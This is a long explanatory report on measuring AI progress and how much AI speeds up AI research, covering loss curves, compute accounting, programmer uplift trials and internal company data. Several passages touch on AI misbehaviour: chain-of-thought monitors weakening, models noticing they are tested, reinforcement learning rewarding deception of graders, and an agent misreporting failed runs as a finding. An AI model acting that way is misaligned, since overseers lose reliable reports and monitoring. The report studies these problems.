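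The sevenfold change is much larger than the doublings found by other measures, largely because the first line is so flat. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, from almost three years earlier. OpenAI made great progress in between, but almost all of it came from reasoning models and other training after pretraining. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore bends in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while the loss curve bends in 2026, when pretraining began to improve again.

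Part of the 2026 fall in loss was catching up. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, already had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, from 2026. OpenAI could have kept its losses lower in 2025 by continuing to train models of that size. Measuring the slope from GPT-5.2 counts the return to GPT-4.5's level as new progress. Catching up cannot explain the further fall to 0.76, so pretraining did improve quickly in 2026.

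Changes in measurement could distort the curve too. OpenAI switched tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is not clear whether the chart corrects for this. Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens and a loss of 0.90 per token. A tokenizer that cuts the same passage into 1,100 tokens lowers the loss per token to 0.82, even if the model predicts the passage equally well. That drop is as big as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Dividing the passage's total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens solves the problem.

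The philosopher Toby Ord raised another concern, that newer models do better on a test made of code because they train on more code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov partly addresses this concern by measuring the losses of 19 open-weight models on web text, code and a mixture of other data. After correcting for tokenizers, he found that the three losses were strongly correlated. This may not hold for OpenAI's models, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

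Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's losses since Claude 1 in 2023. Each company uses its own code to calculate loss, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their heights. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chart includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest released model. Outsiders learned of the November model within weeks, so disclosures like this shorten the delay that makes public benchmark scores a late signal.

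Neither curve shows why loss fell. A company can lower it by using more compute, by having people invent better methods, or by having AI invent them. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. If loss were falling faster at the same compute, that would rule out bigger training runs as the cause and point to better algorithms or data. Growth models predict this pattern for the second stage. Determining how much of the improvement came from AI would still require evidence from inside the company.

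### A limit based on loss

Pachocki published the data to support his proposal that developers adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit to not crossing a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. Pachocki expects these monitors to work less well on models in the 0.68–0.70 range, and expects models to notice more often that they are being tested.

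His argument for loss is that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better compression, no matter how much of the development AI does. Unlike a limit on staff or chips, a limit on loss would apply equally whether people or AI found the improvement. He also thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive in quick succession as early as 2027.

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, but sees three problems with using it as a limit. The first is that it misses reinforcement learning. His examples use the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index:

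| Model | Loss on OpenAI's scale | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a better base model but scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. oaoage reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

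At a fixed loss, the 19 open-weight models Ivanov studied still gained 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 52% of the pace of the open-weight frontier (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). If this result carries over to the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve progress. It might slow progress even less, because all 19 were reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the big jump from introducing reasoning. Companies under a cap would also put much more effort into whatever the cap didn't restrict.

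The second problem is that developers can game the measured loss through the training setup or the format of the evaluation text. Comparisons between companies are also easy to distort by accident. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. OpenAI staff replied that this was not hard to correct.

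Deliberate gaming is harder to prevent, because a limit would reward companies for making their models look worse. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could be arbitrarily capable. A subtler version would give one token in a thousand a probability of *e*^−100, which would raise the average loss by 0.1, enough to make a model at 0.68 look like one at 0.78. Davidmanheim still considers pretraining loss harder to game than most alternatives, except by deliberate sabotage on a known dataset.

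This problem is much smaller when loss is only an indicator. Without a limit, a company gains nothing by appearing weaker, and its researchers need an accurate number for their own planning. Governments or companies that turned loss into a limit could make it a less reliable measure of progress.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which could be riskier. Reinforcement learning sometimes rewards a model for deceiving the grader. According to Lorica, Kaplan also warns that companies could spend the wait finding better training methods. They would have a stock of unused improvements when the limit rose, and the next model might be a bigger jump than if there had been no limit.

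As an alternative, Kaplan proposes using several measures together: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic has begun to estimate the last of these from its own records, and also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. These measures are closer to the dangers a limit is meant to prevent, and a company would find it harder to game all of them at once. But capability indices have no natural unit, and there is no agreed method yet for measuring the other two. Loss is a narrower measure, but two companies could agree within weeks on how to calculate it.

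### How companies divide their compute

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argued for limiting the compute that goes into research instead of the models that come out of it. That would require knowing how a company divides its chips between research, training and customers, which would also help tell the stages apart. In the growth models, automated researchers run on chips, so a company whose AI does most of its research should devote a large share of its compute to internal AI agents. If it expected those agents to speed up its progress, it would also have a reason to take chips from paying customers.

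Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how the accounting could work. A company would log every job that runs on its chips, recording the chip hours, the person or program that started it, and the model and data involved. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent hours on an Nvidia H100. AI and human reviewers would then decide which jobs raise capability, and the company would add an estimate for idle chips. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Each disclosure would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classified as not raising capability.

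Their example of a disclosure uses invented numbers:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Research and development that raises capability | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results then used in training | 2% |
| Programs that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that is deliberately slowing down, 20% goes to raising capability and 51% to customers. They think strict auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if the company tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to detect a shift of this size, but not a gradual change of a few points per quarter.

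The hardest part is defining research that raises capability. Dean and Larsen count any work that raises capability, even if it also improves safety. They include generating training data and running AI agents that help with the research. They admit many cases are unclear. For example, a conversation with a customer becomes capability work if the company later trains on it. Using the same model to write code could be research, product development or safety work, depending on what the code is for.

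*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three requirements for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should slow progress substantially, companies should not be able to escape it by relabelling their work, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three, but it would leave no compute for safety research or for giving outsiders access to models. Westover and Sheffield therefore exempt some kinds of work, and in doubtful cases prefer to count too much rather than too little as capability research.

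That preference makes sense for a limit. For an indicator, it would make the share too high, though the trend would still be informative if the company applied the same rules every time. Westover and Sheffield also treat work that uses little compute as negligible, which is riskier for an indicator. Magic's half-million-dollar run would barely register in Anthropic's accounts, but it matched a model that had taken about fifty times as many operations to train. Counting chip hours can show how much effort a company puts into capability, but it could miss the most important discoveries.

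## Trials on real work

Trials on real work test whether a model is useful to people in their jobs, which chip accounts and benchmarks don't show. Researchers take tasks that people already do, let AI do them or help with them, and compare the results with what people achieve alone. They judge the results by the standards of the job, such as whether a project's maintainers would accept the code or a client would pay for the drawing.

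Some trials compare people who have AI with people who don't. This measures uplift, which Cotra had to infer from growth equations. Others compare AI working alone with a professional to measure how much work AI could take over completely, which matters more for the stage when AI does nearly all AI research. Either comparison is possible in any occupation (physicians and an AI system have diagnosed the same simulated cases), but programming is especially relevant because AI research involves so much of it.

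### METR's 2025 trial with programmers

The best-known uplift trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), used the AI tools of February to June 2025. Its 16 participants were programmers who had contributed to their open-source projects for five years on average. These mature projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and most had strict standards for new contributions.

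Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on each task. When they could, they were free to choose any AI tool or none, and most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers earned $150 an hour, usually recorded their screens, and reported how long they worked on each task, including time spent on changes that the project's reviewers asked for.

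Defining the tasks before the coin flip avoids a problem in earlier field studies. Those studies found gains of 14% to 51% by counting lines of code, saved changes or submissions, all of which AI can increase without any more work getting done. The same happened in this trial, where programmers wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, so counting lines would have shown a large gain.

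The stopwatch gave the opposite result. Across 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, programmers needed 19% more time when they could use AI. The raw difference was even larger, at 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% allows for that. Nobody had expected a slowdown:

| Source of the figure | Change in working time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
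| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

For every 100 minutes that tasks would have taken without AI, they took 119 with it. A programmer who thought AI had cut the time by 20% must have believed that the same work would otherwise have taken about 149 minutes. The programmers' forecasts separated long tasks from short ones fairly well, so their error was specifically about AI's effect. Surveys that ask AI company staff to estimate how much AI speeds up their own work could contain the same error.

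Screen recordings showed that programmers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: too much optimism about AI, the programmers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size of those projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI did not use.

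The 44% of programmers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the rest, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours, so inexperience with the tools doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. The more serious limit is that the trial tested experts on code they knew well, and they have the least to gain from help. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial is good evidence about the tools of early 2025 and about how badly people judge their own uplift, but it can't show how much today's agents help.

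### The missing control group

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to find out how the effect was changing. The trial used newer tools and covered more than 800 tasks by 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) published the results in February but warned readers not to trust them.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
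| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The results lean towards a speed-up, but both of the newer intervals include zero. The larger problem is that programmers kept themselves or some of their tasks out of the trial. More of them than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made programmers less willing to work without AI.

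One participant described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a programmer has one task like that and nine others that take 2 hours either way. All ten would take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 47%. If the programmer withholds the 20-hour task, the trial will show no saving. METR therefore regards its estimates as a likely lower bound, though it thinks the problem affects a minority of programmers and tasks, which limits the bias.

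However, adding the missing task back could overstate the gain. Perhaps nobody would have spent 20 hours on it without AI, and it was worth doing only because AI made it quick. The time saved would then be a poor measure of the value gained. Some programmers told METR that they now chose different kinds of tasks to suit what AI does well.

Agents that run in parallel also make time savings hard to measure. If a programmer runs three agents at once and an hour later has three finished tasks that would each have taken an hour by hand, output has tripled, but each task still took an hour from start to finish. Programmers could report only the minutes of attention they gave each task, but several said this was hard when they switched to other work while an agent ran.

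An 18% time saving means working 1.2 times as fast, and the favourable end of the interval gives only 1.6 times. Both are far below the four- to ninefold uplift that Cotra inferred for Anthropic's researchers in October 2026. They don't refute that estimate, because new models came out in the months between the trial and the estimate, and the most enthusiastic AI users were the most likely to stay out of the trial. METR thinks programmers in early 2026 probably got more help from AI than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

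### Code that passes the tests

The slowdown in the first trial was puzzling because the same generation of models did well on software benchmarks. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a smaller experiment that suggests a reason. AI agents worked alone on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. One of the agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which many programmers in the first trial had used.

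The agent's code passed the project maintainers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR (2025) then reviewed some of the submissions by hand, as a maintainer would, and counted a submission as complete only if it had no faults of several kinds. None of the submissions it reviewed was ready to merge without changes. Typical faults were too few tests of the new code, formatting that broke the project's rules, and poor code quality.

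A programmer in the trial who received such code had to repair it before submitting, and in a familiar project that could easily take longer than writing it from scratch. Popular benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified also grade by running tests, so a model could score near the maximum with work that maintainers would send back.

Still, code can be close to acceptable without being ready to merge. Becker and colleagues described the agents' ability to get the core of a task right as immense progress over one or two years. Developers can also train models to fix some faults that a program can check, such as formatting. It is harder to check whether new code suits a project's design, so models may improve more slowly there. Test scores could therefore rise faster than the share of work that people can use, or more slowly once agents get the core right and only the formatting needs fixing.

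### Office tasks and freelance projects

Two collections of paid work extend the comparison beyond programming, and the same models got strikingly different results on them.

GDPval was the first of these trials to appear. OpenAI announced it in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) and named it after gross domestic product. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. According to a summary of *GDPval*, the full set has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI has published 220 of them with their instructions and reference files. Experts compare finished pieces of work, choose the one they prefer and explain their choice in writing.

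When GDPval launched, the best models were approaching the quality of industry experts, and Epoch AI reported that they matched the experts soon afterwards. According to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), performance more than doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-5, in little more than a year. Axios quotes OpenAI's report describing the improvement as "super-linear", while the abstract of *GDPval* describes it as roughly linear. The difference matters little, because a score based on how often AI beats an expert should follow the same S-shaped curve as other benchmark scores.

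The Remote Labor Index (RLI), created by Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, consists of freelance projects. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, its 240 projects cover 23 fields and represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. That averages 25 hours and more than $580 per project. Scale AI puts the median project at about 11.5 hours and $200, so a few large projects account for much of the work. Because the index counts every project equally, AI could complete many small projects successfully while covering only a little of the total value.

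An agent has to complete each project by itself, and human graders compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* gives the first results as 2.5% for the agent Manus, 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7% for GPT-5. These rates correspond to six, five and four projects out of 240, so each agent is only one project ahead of the next.

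The best project completion rate was still below 5% in mid-2026, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*. That figure may already be out of date, because the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more projects than their predecessors.

The contrast with GDPval is partly due to the kind of work. RLI includes architecture, 3D design, animation and audio, which require specialised software and the ability to judge how the result looks or sounds. Tech Brew (2025) reported that agents handed in corrupt or empty files, skipped parts of the instructions or produced inconsistent material. Bing Liu, Scale AI's director of research, told Tech Brew that agents were good at writing reports, solving software problems and combining data, but struggled with complicated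 tools, ambiguous briefs and long tasks. GDPval's office tasks are closer to the work agents do well.

The two percentages also have different meanings. If two equally good professionals competed on GDPval, each would win about half the time, so a score of 50% means the AI is as good as the professionals. On RLI, a score of 50% would mean half the projects fell short of the professional's work.

A long project also gives an agent more chances to fail. Suppose a client rejects the whole project if any one of 20 requirements is missing, and the agent's chance of meeting each requirement doesn't depend on the others:

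| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance that the whole project passes |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 83% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

An agent that gets 83% of the details right would score about as low as the first agents on RLI. Real failures tend to cluster in the same projects, so real pass rates would be higher than in the table, but the pattern should be similar. The automation rate stays near zero through a long period of improvement and then rises quickly. A low rate is therefore good evidence that few clients could hand over their projects now, but it is weak evidence that many clients are still years from being able to. The later rise could be mistaken for an acceleration in progress, as could the steep middle of a benchmark's curve.

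GDPval and RLI correspond to different stages of transformation. A GDPval-style draft that an expert likes can save time even if someone has to correct it, and OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, told Axios that he saw the economic value "as a complement to workers". RLI measures whether AI could do the work without the worker. Even high scores on both would not show that AI could do a whole job alone, because in a real job somebody first has to work out what the task is. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on these tests to track real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained.

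### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI to do his own work tasks, and it failed all of them. He forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. The trial had the advantage that Epoch AI knows exactly what its own jobs require.

Epoch then built a larger test, with 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee, and had one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 23 October 2026). Graders checked the work against a list of requirements that an employee would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

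In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with an average score of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements. The work on every task would have gone back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

In one failure especially relevant to AI research, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then wrongly presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Noticing the mistake takes the kind of skill that automation is supposed to replace. If an expert has to check the work, AI that gets two thirds of it right may save much less than two thirds of the time.

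Epoch published results for six newer models on 17 November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard for employees on any task. Two Claude models did meet the standard for contractors in analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important findings.

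The gap between the two leading models suggests that the index misses something that matters in Epoch's work, perhaps because so many benchmarks have answers that a computer can check. But two tasks may be enough to produce a gap that size. If the average covers eleven tasks, as in October, passing two that the other model failed completely would be worth 18 points. At face value, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points between the two rounds while OpenAI's stayed the same, but there are also too few results to call this a trend.

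### Size, speed and moving standards

More data would narrow these uncertainties, but real work is expensive to study. The first METR trial had a margin of error of about 18 points either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 5 points would take roughly 14 times as many tasks, or about 3,400. At the original rate, the programmers' pay alone would be about $1 million.

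Results also arrive late. METR reported on its second trial six months after starting it, and at the pace of the past two years, the time horizon of the best models grows about three- to fourfold in six months. Even a careful uplift trial can therefore end up measuring tools that people have already replaced. Graded collections are quicker, since Epoch could test new models within weeks, but experts still have to read the work.

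Grading with AI would be cheaper, and OpenAI offers automatic grading for the public GDPval tasks. However, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. If a grader shares that bias, scores could rise without the work improving, and the trial would lose much of its advantage over an ordinary benchmark.

METR could rebuild a control group in several ways. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, which might persuade more people to work without AI for a while. It could also assign everyone the same fixed tasks, which would prevent people from withholding any but make the work less realistic. Or it could assign each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would remove most of the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but even more people would probably refuse to join, and the comparison would need a larger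 sample. METR also plans to use records of how people work with AI, which require no control group but can't show how long the same work would have taken without it.

The standard for acceptable work can also move. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing solved tasks keeps the test difficult, but the finding that no model passed any task then applies only to the tasks that remained. If a test dropped every task AI could do, models could score zero for years while AI took over one task after another. Human standards can rise too. If professionals use AI to improve their work, a model has to get better just to keep the same score against them.

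## Data from inside AI companies

A few AI companies hold the most useful records of how people work with AI, because AI would speed up AI research there first. These companies do most of the research at the frontier, and their staff use new models before anyone else. Anthropic's chart of its engineers' output in *When AI builds itself* marks separate dates for when staff got access to Claude Mythos Preview and when it was released.

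Staff also use AI on a scale that few outsiders could afford. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. One in ten used more than $7,000. A follow-up in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), put the median at $2,400 a day, or $600,000 a year at 250 working days. The effect on output would hardly show up in national statistics. If 5,000 researchers each did the work of ten, the gain would equal 45,000 extra workers, about 0.03% of the American workforce.

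Spending and running time show how much researchers use AI, but not how much useful work it does. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June, but an agent can spend hours repeating a mistake.

### Code written by AI

Data on the share of code that AI writes is easy to collect but is the weakest evidence about research. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. By September the share was over 90%, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which draws on a securities filing.

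The share of code written by AI saturates like a benchmark. When it rises from 90% to 98%, the total amount of code per human-written line grows fivefold, from ten lines to fifty, but the share rises by only eight percentage points.

Code per engineer has no upper limit, but its reported growth is implausibly fast. Anthropic reported that it was eight times its 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026, and according to the filing, it was more than 45 times that level in the third. If both figures count the same thing and code measured output, each engineer got over five times as much done in the third quarter as in the second. Yet Anthropic said in August that AI had not doubled the pace of its research.

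Lines of code overstate output, partly because AI makes code so easy to produce that people ask for code they would never have written themselves. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic didn't save four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on them. AI can also use more lines to do the same job, as it did in METR's 2025 trial.

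Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. Suppose it takes up 40% of the week. If AI did all of it instantly, the engineer would work 1.7 times as fast, however many lines the AI produced.

The timing of the growth in code is better evidence of AI's effect than the amount of growth. Code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025 when Claude began to run code itself, and rose faster in 2026 when agents began to work for longer. This makes it likely that AI caused the growth, though research could have grown much less.

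OpenAI's count of experiments measures research more directly, but increases in it are harder to attribute to AI. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI points out that its available compute had also grown significantly since 2025, so researchers could have run more experiments even without agents.

### What staff report

Researchers can discount code that nobody needed, so their own estimates should be closer to the truth. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams on how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, counting only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

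The programmers in METR's first trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. An error of the same size at Anthropic would reduce the fourfold gain to about 2.7-fold, which is still large. Nobody knows whether people misjudge newer tools by as much.

In May 2026, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey. Anthropic had used it in a February risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion because of other evidence, but thought the survey did little to support it. METR considered the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and objected to the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

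METR's most important objection was that Anthropic's argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. Because Anthropic was looking for the third stage, it could have missed the second.

The March poll had more respondents and asked for an amount, which makes it better suited to detecting a partial speed-up. But a larger sample doesn't correct a mistake that everyone makes. Staff have to imagine working without AI, which gets harder the longer they use it. Chan and colleagues point out that staff can also underestimate the speed-up, because they get used to their tools and expect more of them, and because they may stop thinking of a task as part of their job once AI has taken it over completely.

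Interviews and usage records can help check what people report in surveys. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 people and studied how staff used Claude Code (Anthropic, 2025).

A fourfold gain for each researcher also doesn't make research four times as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled. This is compatible with a fourfold gain. If labour and compute matter equally and compute is fixed, four times the labour doubles research effort, and 2.7 times the labour raises it 1.6-fold.

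METR drew on extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Research that AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure that relies on ratings of specific kinds of work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it alongside figures on the oversight of agents and the use of compute. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method:

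1. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from July 2026, using work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, of which 378 are the most specific categories.
3. Claude investigated how staff carry out the tasks and how much AI contributes.
4. A separate Claude model rated the work on a scale that Epoch AI proposed, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people.

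At AL4, one step below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. By these ratings, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but AI did none of it fully autonomously.

A rough calculation suggests that the collaborative work may matter more for now. If these percentages are shares of the time the work would take without AI, and work led by AI takes no human time, staff would get 1.35 times as much done. If collaboration also halved the time needed for another 64% of the work, they would get 2.4 times as much done.

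Claude rates its own contribution, which is an obvious weakness. Using a second Claude model doesn't remove a bias that both models share, and Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A constant bias couldn't explain the rise from 1% to 26%, but it could make both figures too high or too low. People could check for bias by rating a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. With 400 tasks, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations enough access to verify the figures.

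The size of the jump also depends on where the line between "collaborates" and "leads" falls. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes AI as taking the lead when it makes more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. If many kinds of work were just below that line, a modest improvement could have pushed them all over it within a few months. Publishing the share of work at every level on both dates would show whether that happened.

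The list of tasks could also distort the trend. The tasks came from July, so the list omits work that people had stopped doing by then and includes work that exists only because AI made it easy. More cleanup jobs like the 800 fixes would raise Claude's share even if Claude took over nothing that researchers used to do.

### Tasks finished without help

OpenAI measures whether agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. This is stronger evidence than a rating of who leads, because the researchers wanted the results. For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded at each task and estimated how long the task would have taken a person. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear.

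The November report estimates that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code that serves models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes agents as great at watching tests but shaky at writing core code.

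This spread means the overall success rate can rise even if agents don't improve. If half the tasks were monitoring and half were serving code, agents would succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring grew to three quarters of the tasks, they would succeed 66% of the time. OpenAI reports that monitoring was among the uses of agents that grew notably between January and August. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as they come to trust agents, which would hide real progress. Success rates for each kind of work over time would help separate these effects.

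Whether agents needed help matters a lot for judging which stage we are in. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data involved at least one human intervention. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the intervention data, since interns need supervision, but both describe the second stage rather than the third.

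High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote. That suggests people still make the main decisions, though an important decision can take only a sentence to write down.

Anthropic has tried to test this kind of judgement directly. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestions with what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time, and that of Mythos Preview, which came five months later, 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the 51% doesn't mean that Opus 4.5's judgement equalled theirs. The improvement between models is more informative, but with 129 cases each percentage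 has a margin of error of eight or nine points.

AI does far better when people have already set the goal and how success is scored. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model must speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

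In a more open-ended project, Anthropic asked agents to research how to use a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the results of weak supervision and those of training on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

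OpenAI also has some incidental evidence of how AI is changing its work. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and one team has stopped holding office hours. These changes are weak evidence about agents' scientific judgement, but they show that agents now provide some of the help that colleagues used to give.

### Naam's gap between benchmarks and real work

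Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark-based forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. Naam estimates the length of real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, then compares it with a METR-style time horizon extrapolated from each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as the estimate from real tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

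Naam also compares the same companies with the best models of 1 September, whose extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Dividing gives the lengths behind the ratios, assuming that Naam used the same internal estimates throughout:

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Real tasks, 80% success | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Extrapolation for the same model, 80% success | 6.6 hours | 6.2 hours |

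The extrapolations of six to seven hours are reasonable. METR's longest measured time horizon in November was about 40 hours at 50% success, which implies roughly 8 to 13 hours at 80%, depending on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 26.7-hour figure therefore looks too high, so the 33-fold and 41-fold ratios are more credible than the larger ones.

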